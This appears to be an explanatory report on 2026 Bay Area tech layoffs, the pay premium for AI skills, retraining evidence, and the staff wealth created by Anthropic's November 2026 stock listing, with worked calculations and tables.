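Cao (2026) reported in *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* that tech layoffs across the Bay Area had passed 10,000 by late June. If this count and the Silicon Valley count use similar methods, roughly seven in ten of these layoffs were in Silicon Valley and the rest were in San Francisco, Oakland and other places. The regional total can therefore rise sharply even if mass layoffs in San Francisco fall.

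San Francisco has a different mix of employers. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, told Mission Local (2026) that companies in the city had received 60 percent of US venture capital investment in AI over the past three years. In 2025 they received nearly $190 billion, shared among 2,500 AI start-ups. The average was $76 million each, though a few companies got most of the money. A start-up with 30 employees is too small to be required to file a WARN notice, even if it lays off all of them. The city had also already lost more than 30,000 tech jobs in recent years, which left fewer for large employers to cut.

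Fewer notices in San Francisco would therefore not necessarily mean that its job seekers were better off. Egan said that tech companies created jobs and rented offices during earlier booms. This time the city took in far more money while tech jobs disappeared, and occupied office space fell by about 7.5 million square feet in three years.

Layoffs continued through the autumn but did not speed up across the state. From July to November, employers in all industries filed WARN notices covering 32,963 workers, or about 6,600 a month, according to Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026). The total for the last 30 days of that period was similar, at 6,757. In October, *Tri-Valley employers implement mass layoffs* (Lyman, 2026) reported new cuts at Workday, Tinner's former employer, and at the hospital and insurance group Kaiser, so moving into health care did not guarantee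 a secure job.

On December 2, *LinkedIn, Cisco announce 252 more Bay area job cuts* (Mullick, 2026) reported the most recent layoff notices, from Cisco and LinkedIn. All 252 cuts are permanent, according to 星島日報's *灣區科技裁員潮未止 思科LinkedIn再裁252人* (2026), and the 182 at Cisco's South Bay offices take effect in January 2027.

### How long people stay out of work, and what they earn later

In early 2026, about 30 percent of unemployed Californians across all occupations had been looking for work for at least half a year, PPIC found. This overstates the chance that a newly laid-off person will search that long, because people with long searches are more likely to be unemployed at the moment of the count. The evidence that tech workers search for longer is only indirect. Mena cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in which unemployed people with advanced degrees were among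 those struggling most to find a job. On LinkedIn, Wong found laid-off workers who had been searching for more than two years, some of whom had lost their homes.

It is too early to measure the later earnings of tech workers who lost their jobs in 2026. Older research on other layoffs suggests that workers' earnings suffer long after they find new jobs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, used Social Security records to follow American men who lost a job in a mass layoff after holding it for at least three years. It compared their earnings over the next 20 years with those of similar men who kept their jobs. The average loss was worth 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

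For an engineer who earned $200,000 a year, those losses would be:

1.4 × $200,000 = $280,000

2.8 × $200,000 = $560,000

National unemployment was about 4 percent in late 2026, which points to the smaller loss. But the rate probably matters as a measure of how hard it is to find comparable work, and tech workers had a much harder time finding it than a 4 percent rate implies. On the other hand, most of the men in the study were not software engineers, and many had skills that were useful mainly to their old employer. Programmers can more easily use their skills at another company, as long as there is still demand for them.

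That condition did not hold for many people after the last tech boom. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, by the economists Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray, follows skilled French workers who started their careers in information technology in the late 1990s. They earned about 5 percent more at first than similar people who had started in other industries, but about 6 percent less fifteen years later. Hombert and Matray argue that they fell behind because what they learned during the boom quickly went out of date. The study covers everyone who entered the industry then, including those who never lost a job, so it probably understates the effect on people who did. Zhang, who joined Google at the height of the 2022 boom, is in much the same position, except that he is already looking for his second job.

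## Jobs that ask for AI skills and who gets them

Recruiters advise laid-off tech workers to learn AI skills, and many more job advertisements listed them in 2026. The term can mean anything from using ChatGPT to training a model. These jobs usually pay more than jobs that don't mention AI, but the difference is tiny compared with the nine-figure offers from frontier labs. Most of the new openings are for experienced people.

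### The partial recovery in software jobs

Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed rose almost 15 percent in the United States between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm. Software postings in June were still 27.5 percent below their level of February 2020. The recent rise implies that they were about 37 percent below that level in early 2025, so they have closed about a quarter of the gap. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports a similar rise in tech postings of 13 percent over the year, based on data from the labor-data firm Lightcast.

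The rebound began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software. AI may have raised demand for programmers by making software cheaper, so that companies want more of it. Indeed Hiring Lab takes the timing seriously but doesn't treat it as proof. In its data, the occupations most exposed to AI recovered most in the year to May 2026, but they had also fallen furthest since 2022 and had the most room to recover. The tax deduction for research that Congress restored in July 2025 may have helped too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because software's share of job postings also rose in most of the other large economies Indeed examined.

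Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title, many of them also senior, accounted for 37 percent. Junior jobs may have recovered too, but much more slowly. For example, if half of 100 postings were senior at the start and the total grew by 14, senior postings would have risen from 50 to 60, or 20 percent, and the others from 50 to 54, or 8 percent.

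Other data on entry-level jobs are worse. *Inside the AI Revolution*, from LinkUp, a company that sells job-posting data, reports that entry-level postings have fallen 70 percent since 2022. *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, reports a milder change for the United States. PwC found that entry-level jobs exposed to AI were seven times more likely than others to ask for skills usually expected of senior staff, such as judgment and leadership. It says that these roles had grown 35 percent since 2019, while other entry-level roles had declined 10 percent. The results differ partly because LinkUp's comparison starts in 2022, at the peak of the boom. LinkUp may also have stopped counting some jobs as entry-level once employers asked for more experience.

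These figures are all national. The Bay Area may have recovered less than the country, since California's share of tech jobs has been shrinking for years, or it may have recovered more, because so many AI companies are there. Job postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because companies can advertise one job in several places and some openings go to people they already employ.

### What employers mean by AI skills

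Many statistics on AI jobs use Lightcast's list of AI skills. An advertisement counts as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill on the list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). The list covers AI ethics and governance as well as technical work. Lightcast updates it every year, so some of the reported growth in AI jobs may come from newly added terms.

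Some employers ask for basic AI skills, such as experience with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a model) and summarizing text (Fortune, 2025). A good programmer could learn most of these in a few weeks. Other employers want people who can direct several coding agents and connect them to a company's own data and software. The start-up Serval, which automates the work of corporate IT departments, asks for more advanced skills, though training a frontier model is harder still. It offers $200,000 to $325,000 for an *Applied AI Engineer* who can design AI features and run them in products that customers depend on.

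In April 2026, 5.4 percent of all US postings on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a share of more than 47 percent among software postings. Basic familiarity with AI tools therefore no longer distinguishes applicants for these jobs.

"AI specialist" is an especially confusing label. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses it for any job that requires advanced AI skills "such as prompt engineering or machine learning," a much larger group than the people who build or train models. PwC found that postings for these jobs rose 68.9 percent from 2024 to 2025, against 8.6 percent for all jobs. Cyprus Mail (2026) gave the same two figures as growth since 2019, which makes the surge look gradual. In Britain the rise was 61 percent, but this was partly a recovery from a slump and only brought AI hiring back to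 about its 2022 level, according to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026).

### How to estimate the AI skills premium

The AI skills premium is the extra pay attached to jobs that ask for AI skills, compared with similar jobs that don't. The word "similar" matters a great deal. Here is an invented market in which AI skills add exactly 10 percent to the pay for any given job:

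| | Ads that ask for AI skills | Other ads |
|---|---|---|
| Senior jobs | 80 at $220,000 | 30 at $200,000 |
| Junior jobs | 20 at $132,000 | 70 at $120,000 |
| Average pay | $202,400 | $144,000 |

Comparing only the averages would give a premium of 41 percent, three-quarters of which would come from the larger number of senior jobs in the first column.

The usual remedy is a regression, a statistical method that compares many advertisements while holding other differences fixed. A typical one is:

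ln(pay) = a + b × AI + occupation + place + seniority + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and AI is 1 if the advertisement asks for an AI skill and 0 if it doesn't. The method estimates a separate adjustment for each occupation, place and level of seniority, so the coefficient b measures the difference in pay between advertisements that match on all three. Economists use the logarithm because a skill is more likely to raise pay by a similar percentage across jobs than by a similar number of dollars.

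The coefficient needs converting before it can serve as a percentage. If b is 0.25, a job that asks for AI skills pays e^0.25 times as much as a matching job that doesn't:

e^0.25 = 1.284, a premium of about 28 percent

On a $150,000 job, that is about $42,600 a year.

A person who takes an AI course should expect less, for several reasons. Companies that ask for AI skills may be richer and pay everyone more. The people they hire may be better engineers in ways that an advertisement doesn't record. And a certificate is weaker evidence of skill than two years of building AI products. The premium also goes only to those who get the job. Suppose half of the $42,600 reflects the employer or the person and not the skill, and the course raises the chance of getting such a job by ten percentage points. The expected gain is then:

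0.10 × $21,300 = $2,130 a year

If thousands of other people take the same course, even that may shrink.

### What the estimates say

The newest large estimate, published by PwC in June 2026, puts the average salary premium for AI skills at 62 percent, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Lightcast's *AI Skills Command 28% Salary Premium as Demand Shifts Beyond Tech Industry* (2025) gave a lower figure of 28 percent. A British study described in SUFE Academic Newsletter's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* found a smaller difference when it compared candidates with AI skills to "otherwise comparable" ones.

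| Estimate | Extra advertised pay | Advertisements examined |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, June 2026 | 62% | More than 1 billion in 27 countries, including 449 million in the US |
| PwC, Britain, June 2026 | 34.2% | 122 million |
| Lightcast, July 2025 | 28%, or nearly $18,000 a year | More than 1.3 billion |
| SUFE Academic Newsletter, Britain, undated | 23% | More than 10 million |

The smallest sample here may well give the best estimate. Using a billion advertisements removes almost all random error, but not the bias from comparing different kinds of jobs. In its methodology appendix, PwC explains how it measures exposure to AI, changes in skills and productivity, but not how it calculates the wage premium. Its estimate of the British premium jumped from 11 percent to 34.2 percent in one year. PwC's press release described this as a tripling of wages for workers with AI skills, but only the premium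 tripled. If other pay stayed the same, theirs rose by about 21 percent (1.342 ÷ 1.11), which is still implausibly fast for a whole country. A change in which jobs asked for AI skills seems a more likely explanation.

PwC's worldwide estimates by industry vary just as much, from 16 percent in government to 118 percent in consumer markets. In the United States, the figure for consumer markets is around 150 percent. A retailer's few AI jobs are probably for well-paid engineers at headquarters, while most of its other advertisements are for much lower-paid staff.

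If $18,000 is 28 percent, the ordinary job in Lightcast's comparison pays about $64,000, far less than a software engineer earns. The 28 percent figure therefore describes the economy as a whole, and a laid-off engineer can't count on earning that much more than their old salary.

Matt Deitke's package at Meta averages $62.5 million a year, about 3,500 times the pay premium Lightcast found for AI skills. Unlike his pay, that premium is for skills many people can learn.

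Existing employees may not see the premium in their salaries. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports that employers were paying it through bonuses and performance pools. Pay bands, the salary ranges a company sets for each job level, had not risen to match. An employer can withdraw a bonus more easily than it can cut a salary. Studies of advertised salaries may also miss the part of the premium paid outside salary.

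### What start-ups offer

Start-ups compete for engineers with cash as well as equity. *AI Startups Are Battling for Fresh Tech Talent* (Shibu, 2026) cites Levels.fyi data showing that software engineers at start-ups backed by venture capital earned a median base salary of $200,000 in spring 2026, 25 percent more than in 2022. The article also mentions a recent graduate who was offered a base salary of $400,000, far above the starting salary of around $81,500 that the average computer science graduate of 2026 could expect (Fortune, 2026).

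In autumn 2026 Serval offered a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 vacation as it tried to fill 100 engineering jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). The bonus equals 9 to 15 percent of the annual salary for the advertised role. Serval also paid employees $30,000 for referring someone. The size of that payment suggests that the company doesn't expect to find the right people among the hundreds who apply online, which supports Basem Istanbouli's view that candidates need contacts.

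### Forward-deployed engineers

The fastest-growing AI job in 2026 was forward-deployed engineer. The data company Palantir pioneered the role, in which a software engineer works inside a customer's organization to learn what it needs, then builds and installs the software there. AI companies now want these engineers because many customers buy access to a model and then struggle to connect it to their data and daily work. Fore reports that Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all hiring for the role in September.

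Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites Indeed data showing that postings for the role rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later. Lightcast found growth of more than 1,000 percent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. But 5,330 openings are still fewer than the 8,000 people that Meta alone decided to lay off in 2026, so the role can't absorb many of the industry's unemployed.

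The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, and some roles at Anthropic paid up to $400,000. AI skills account for only part of the 30 percent difference, because the work also requires consulting skills and usually seniority, which employers would pay for anyway.

*Talent Market Fit*, a marketing page from the recruiting firm Hunt Club, estimates that about 17,000 people hold the title and that only about 2,000 Americans are fully qualified. Hunt Club has an incentive to call these people scarce, because employers pay it to find them. But the requirements are demanding. Paul Farnsworth, president of the tech career site Dice, told Fore that knowing how to use the latest tool was no longer enough. Employers want someone who can understand how a customer works and build something with a measurable result.

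Farnsworth advised tech workers to use AI in their current jobs and record how much time or money it saved. This is good advice, but laid-off workers have no current job in which to follow it. A project they build at home won't show that a company with old software and cautious managers relied on it. Someone who followed the advice a year before being laid off is in a much better position.

Beginners may have a way in. JC Christian, a co-founder of the search firm behind the estimate of 2,000, suggested hiring junior engineers to work under the best ones, in Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Forward deployed engineering heats up again* says that technology consultancies have long hired many new graduates for similar work, which experienced engineers often don't want. LinkUp, however, says that the role is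 not an entry-level job. LinkUp's description is more useful to someone looking for a job in 2026 because it covers what employers advertise now, while the other two describe what employers could do if they can't find enough senior people.

### Meta's transfers

A worker can also move toward AI without changing employers. On May 18, two days before its layoffs, Meta told staff that it was reassigning 7,000 of them to new groups working on AI agents, apps and related products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). That is nearly as many as it laid off. It was, at least nominally, one of the largest moves from ordinary tech jobs into AI by any company.

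In practice, much of the AI work was preparing training data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a unit of 6,500 people where staff called it "the gulag" and the chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious." Meta had told the engineers and product managers to join or quit, according to The Free Press Journal. They wrote coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. It's unclear how far this group overlaps with the 7,000, since the unit was already about three months old in June, but adding the two numbers would probably count many people twice.

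In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely estimates that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to this work. According to a Reuters investigation he quotes, Meta's leaders planned to shrink many teams by 60 percent through layoffs and transfers, and to have groups of three to five people, helped by AI, do the work of 10 to 20. On the night before the May layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg called off a second round of cuts planned for November. The transfers were therefore part of a plan to need fewer engineers, not primarily a way to retrain them for better jobs.

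Meta soon reversed parts of it. In June it let drafted employees choose whether to stay in the unit, according to The State of AI. In September it asked some people there to become managers again, as dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) reported.

The transferred employees were still better off than those who lost their jobs, because they kept their pay and could look for other work while employed. They may also have learned something useful about where models fail. But writing test problems is very different from deciding how to train a model, and a new employer would probably notice that.

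### Training models by the hour

People without a job can do similar work on contract. In November 2026, platforms such as Mercor were offering professionals $100 an hour or more to train AI models (Malone, 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*). At $100 an hour, a full-time year of 2,000 hours would bring in $200,000, but few contractors can count on that many hours. Someone who gets 15 hours a week for 40 weeks earns $60,000, normally without equity or health insurance.

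The work can also end abruptly. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI told about 1,500 data annotators to stop work and take tests in subjects such as coding and finance. It dismissed a third of them the next day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Specialize or die*. xAI then said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Demand shifts toward harder subjects as models get better at the easy ones, so these jobs pay experts well for as long as their help still improves the models. The work can support someone during a long job search, but it seems unlikely to lead to a research job at a lab.

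### Does retraining lead to jobs?

Jonathan Denno trained after his layoff and then got a contract at Apple. His case is encouraging, but an experiment gives better evidence than a single example. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), Fabian Stephany and colleagues showed about 1,700 British and American recruiters pairs of invented résumés for software engineers, office assistants and graphic designers. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview invitation by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the skills at random, the difference can't come from better candidates being more likely to have them.

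However, the recruiters were not filling real jobs, and an interview may not lead to an offer. The advantage may also fade as more applicants list the same skills. The experiment tests the effect of listing AI skills on a résumé, so it can't show whether a course makes anyone better at the work.

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, tracked the earnings of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s. A year of college courses raised their long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical courses raised them by about 14 and 29 percent, while less technical ones had little or no effect. This is good evidence that retraining can work when the content is demanding. But a weekend certificate in prompting involves far less study than a year of courses,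 and software engineers have less to gain from basic courses because they already have technical training.

### Chances by occupation, seniority and age

Experienced software engineers who have already built AI products for customers have the best chances of being hired. Experienced engineers who haven't worked with AI come next, because they can learn the tools quickly and most of the new postings are for senior people. But experience doesn't guarantee a job. Daniel DePaolo, an experienced engineer, became a shuttle driver, and Juan Ruiz, who also had AI skills, got no calls back.

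People outside engineering have fewer options. An account manager like Istanbouli has the customer skills that a forward-deployed engineer needs and many programmers lack, but would need years to learn to build production software. Jobs in AI sales, training or governance are more realistic, and the broad definition of AI skills includes some of them. Learning to use AI in a familiar job is probably a better choice than trying to become a machine-learning engineer.

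Young workers would gain the most from a first AI job but have the most trouble getting one. Employment has fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, and employers increasingly require judgment that people usually acquire at work, even for the entry-level jobs that remain. A few graduates of top programs get extraordinary offers, but those offers are a poor guide to everyone else's chances.

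Older workers benefit from the demand for seniority but may face age discrimination. In the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, AI skills offset some or all of the disadvantage of being older, most strongly among office assistants. A 55-year-old engineer may therefore have more reason than a 35-year-old to put recent AI work at the top of a résumé. The older engineer also has fewer working years to recover the cost of a long course.

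## Anthropic's stock market listing and the class divide among tech workers

Anthropic, the frontier AI lab that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. By that evening, almost all of its about 5,300 employees were millionaires on paper. Six months earlier, Meta, about 30 miles to the south, had been laying off thousands of people.

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, and its seven founders sold another 23.6 million of their own. Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Many news reports gave a figure of $81.3 billion, which excludes the private sale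 and 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Even that smaller figure beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June.

Apart from the founders, employees got none of this money. They gained because the sale put a public price on equity they already held.

### What the staff's equity was worth

Anthropic's registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, gives the necessary figures, which Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The calculation below takes the $2.91 off the value of each option and treats the other awards as costing the employee nothing:

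1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion

1.1 billion × $83 = $91 billion

$144 billion + $91 billion = $235 billion

$235 billion ÷ 5,300 = about $44 million each

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives almost the same total, $232 billion. This is a good estimate of what the awards were worth but a rougher one of what each employee had, because it leaves out shares that employees had already bought outright and counts unvested awards at full value.

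The average for current staff also depends on how much former employees own. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites a rule in the final prospectus that let directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees, but not founders, sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. That was 10 percent of their restricted shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), so the group held about 3.15 billion restricted shares. If former employees owned a tenth of the $235 billion, the average for current staff would be $40 million.

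Some people who left early probably missed out on these gains. Someone with 100,000 vested options at $2.91 would have needed $291,000 to exercise them, often within 90 days of leaving and with tax on top, before the shares could be sold on a public market. At $83 each, those shares were worth $8.3 million. A person with savings or a rich family could take that risk much more easily than one without.

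### The typical employee had about a quarter of the average

The investment firm Hill used a model to estimate that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held more than $1 million in equity, Firoz reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*. Hill estimated that up to 2,800 of them held more than $10 million and 598 held more than $100 million.

The median employee ranks about 2,650th of 5,300, just inside the group with more than $10 million. If holdings decline smoothly between Hill's two upper thresholds, the median is about $11 million, a quarter of the mean.

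The 598 people at the top pull the mean up. If the 2,200 employees with between $10 million and $100 million averaged $30 million, and the 2,300 with between $1 million and $10 million averaged $4 million, those two groups would together hold about $75 billion. That would leave $160 billion for the top 598, or roughly $270 million each. On these guesses, 11 percent of the staff would own 68 percent of its equity. Hill's numbers are also uncertain. CNBC's count, which Fore cites, was "at least 400" people above $100 million.

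Differences in skill can't explain most of this spread. At a share price of $83, an employee granted $1 million in shares at $2.91 each would hold $28.5 million, while one granted the same amount in June 2026, at about $59 each, would hold $1.4 million. The early employee took a much bigger risk, since most start-ups fail, but may have been no better at the job.

### Why other reports said $433 billion

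Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the combined wealth of the staff and founders at roughly $433 billion, citing an analysis by the financier Steve Rattner. This figure includes the founders and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17. The two estimates fit together well:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff's options and awards at $83 | $235 billion |
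| Extra value of the same awards at $97.17 | $41 billion |
| The founders' remaining 1.66 billion shares at $97.17 | $161 billion |
| Total | $437 billion |

Rattner noted that $433 billion was more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of Americans. Many large fortunes exceed that total, because households in that third often owe nearly as much as they own.

The headline on Fore's article wrongly said staff had gained the money "overnight." In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) used a count of about 16.94 billion shares, including options and other rights to shares, which gives a June price of about $59. The rise from $59 to $83 added some $70 billion to the staff's awards, or an average of $13 million each. Staff already had the rest of the gain on paper, and the listing mainly made it visible and easier to sell.

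### Limits on selling, taxes and a falling price

Insiders usually agree not to sell for some time after a listing, to avoid flooding the market. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell 10 percent of their holdings from the first trade, so at the offer price the median employee could have sold about $1.1 million of shares on the first day. These employees can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, presumably early in 2027, and the rest in stages.

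Income tax would have taken about half of that. The US taxes shares from restricted stock units as wages, based on their value the day the employee receives them. It taxes the profit on most options the same way, though some options qualify for lower rates if the holder waits before selling. A Californian with an income in the millions pays top rates of 37 percent in federal income tax, 13.3 percent in state income tax and 2.35 percent for Medicare, nearly 53 percent in all. At those rates, the mean of $44 million would be about $21 million after tax, and the median of $11 million would be about $5 million. If every employee lived in California and the whole $235 billion were taxed as wages, the state would collect about $31 billion over several years. California recently withheld a little over $10 billion a year on all stock pay.

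Holding on to the shares can leave an employee with less after tax if the price falls. Someone who received 10,000 shares at $97.17 would owe about $510,000 in tax. Five days later the shares were worth $819,000, which would leave $309,000 after tax. Selling them all immediately would have left about $460,000.

| Date and time | Share price | Value of the staff's awards | Mean per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
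| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $235 billion | $44 million |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $318 billion | $60 million |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $277 billion | $52 million |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | $251 billion | $47 million |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $232 billion | $44 million |

Public investors who bought at the opening had lost 27 percent by November 24. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price in four trading sessions, Novaknown reports, compared with 21 for SpaceX's.

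It could fall much further. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, argues that the supply of shares will weigh on the price. Agreements not to sell cover about 15.5 billion shares and rights to shares, nearly 14 times as many as the offering contained. But the selling dates are in the prospectus, so investors could already allow for them when they decided what to pay. The business itself is probably the greater risk. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter on revenue of about $17 billion, and it has infrastructure commitments of nearly $901 billion, according to Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*

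Most of the staff would remain wealthy even after a crash. Options with a $2.91 exercise price become worthless only if the shares lose more than 96 percent of their value. If the price dropped 80 percent from its November 24 close, the awards would be worth about $42 billion, or $8 million per employee on average, with a median of around $2 million.

### What the whole company was worth

Reports of Anthropic's total value ranged from about $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* put it at nearly $1.8 trillion. Cameron wrote that the value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and then "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close," though the closing price was only 13 percent below the opening price.

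Most of the confusion comes from two ways of counting shares. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed this out before the price was final, when headline valuations based on the same filing ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The final prospectus, as quoted by MarketWatch, shows 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the sale, or about 13.4 billion existing shares. A "fully diluted" count adds shares that people have a right to receive later, such as those covered by staff options. Adding the newly sold shares to EconoTimes' figure of 16.94 billion gives about 18.4 billion.

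| Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value | Figure in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.52 trillion | $1.5 trillion (Fore) |
| $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $1.27 trillion (Cameron); nearly $1.8 trillion (Free Press Journal) |
| $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.05 trillion | Over $2 trillion (Cameron) |

Anthropic's market value at the offer price, as usually defined, was $1.11 trillion, which is the figure to compare with the market values of other listed companies. The fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion is better for working out who owns what, because options that cost $2.91 to exercise are worth almost as much as shares. On a fully diluted basis, the staff's awards make up about 16 percent of the company and the founders' shares about 9 percent.

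### The founders' pledge

Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares for $280 million and kept about 237 million, worth roughly $19 billion at the November 24 price. All seven have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes:

7 × 237 million × 0.8 × $81.91 = about $109 billion

Each would still have nearly $4 billion in shares, plus the money from the sale. They have not given most of it away yet, and its value will depend on the share price when they do.

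Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI could produce "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." He compared the present with the age of John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune reached about 2 percent of US economic output, equivalent to around $600 billion today. Anthropic's founders and staff together had $433 billion, less than Rockefeller's fortune by this measure.

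Amodei also wrote that AI's leaders should be willing to give away wealth and power, but the pledge covers only wealth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and has no economic value. They can therefore donate nearly all their ordinary shares without losing those votes, although a separate trust chooses most of the board. Employees also receive special shares, but can vote them only on a few matters.

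The founders' pledge would do little to narrow the gap between Anthropic's staff and other tech workers because it doesn't bind employees. Non-founders hold about $232 billion of the equity, and the founders hold about $136 billion.

### Homes and rents in the Bay Area

Bay Area prices, from coffee to apartments, already follow tech workers' pay, according to KQED's *Real Estate, Climate and Wild Parties?*, which expected the listing to widen the gap between the region and the rest of the country. In early December it was still too soon to measure any effect on housing. Home purchases usually take several weeks, so most sales that closed in November had begun before the listing. Employees had also been able to sell only a tenth of their shares.

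The 315 million shares that current and former staff could sell on the first day were worth $26 billion at the offer price, or about $12 billion after tax. At an assumed $2 million per home, that would buy around 6,000 homes without a mortgage, more than one for each employee. The next sale window, after the 2026 results, covers three and a half times as many shares. However, the number of buyers limits home purchases more than the amount of money does. The Bay Area has roughly 3 million homes, so even if all 5,300 employees bought one, they would own less than 0.2 percent of them.

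But prices depend on the few homes for sale at any time. In a hypothetical market, 150 people bid for 100 similar homes, with budgets that rise in steps of $10,000 from $1 million to $2.49 million. The 100 highest bidders get the homes, and the price settles at about $1.5 million, the most the hundredth-highest bidder can pay. If ten people from Anthropic arrive with $3 million each, the price of all 100 homes rises to $1.6 million, an increase of almost 7 percent, and ten people who could have bought a home no longer can.

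Homes differ, so prices would rise most in the neighborhoods that Anthropic's employees like, probably in San Francisco, and less farther away. If 5,000 homes a year are sold in the city and a quarter of the company's staff buy there within a year, they would make 27 percent of the purchases. That could easily raise prices in the city by several percent, while the effect across the whole region would be hard to detect.

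Rents should rise less than home prices, because people with $5 million after tax mostly buy. Some will free up apartments when they move, but the buyers they outbid will keep renting. The loss of more than 30,000 tech jobs in San Francisco puts downward pressure on rents. Higher home prices would help laid-off workers who own, since they could sell and live longer on the proceeds somewhere cheaper, but would make it harder for those who rent to stay.

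### What "class" could mean here

Karl Marx defined class by whether people live on their property or by selling their labor. Max Weber used "social class" for a group of economic positions that people or their children move between easily. By either definition, a large difference in pay is not enough to create a class divide. Surgeons earn far more than junior doctors, for example, but many junior doctors become surgeons.

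A July 2026 Washington Post report, which Slashdot's *As AI Transforms Silicon Valley, Some Tech Workers Face Evaporating Financial Security* quotes at length, illustrates the class divide with the case of a mid-level manager at Meta. She had earned more than $500,000 a year and could afford two nannies and care for a son with disabilities, according to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA. Meta laid her off in May, in the fourth round of cuts she had been through. Her former husband, a designer whom Meta had laid off in 2020, eventually gave up looking for design work and now lifts boxes in a warehouse.

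### Income

While she had her job, the manager was in the same income class as many AI specialists. Fortune China (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering base salaries of more than $400,000, and Meta's median employee received about $417,000 in 2024, including equity. Anthropic's staff costs of over $100,000 per person per month suggest that its total pay is nearly three times Meta's median, though many people earn amounts in between.

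Only the few dozen people with nine-figure pay packages are clearly separate from other tech workers. For everyone else, the largest drop in income comes from losing a job. An engineer who finds a similar job in three months loses a quarter of a year's pay, while one who ends up driving a shuttle may permanently lose most of their income.

### Wealth

The gap in wealth is far larger. The median Anthropic employee's $11 million equals 22 years of the Meta manager's former pre-tax salary, and the mean equals 88 years. Someone who saved $100,000 of that salary a year for ten years would have $1 million plus investment returns.

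The median employee's equity is also enough to live on. If about $5 million is left after tax, spending 4 percent of it a year, a common rule of thumb, would provide roughly $200,000 annually without a job. In Marx's terms, such a person is still an employee but no longer has to be one, unlike the Meta manager, who had to work despite her high salary.

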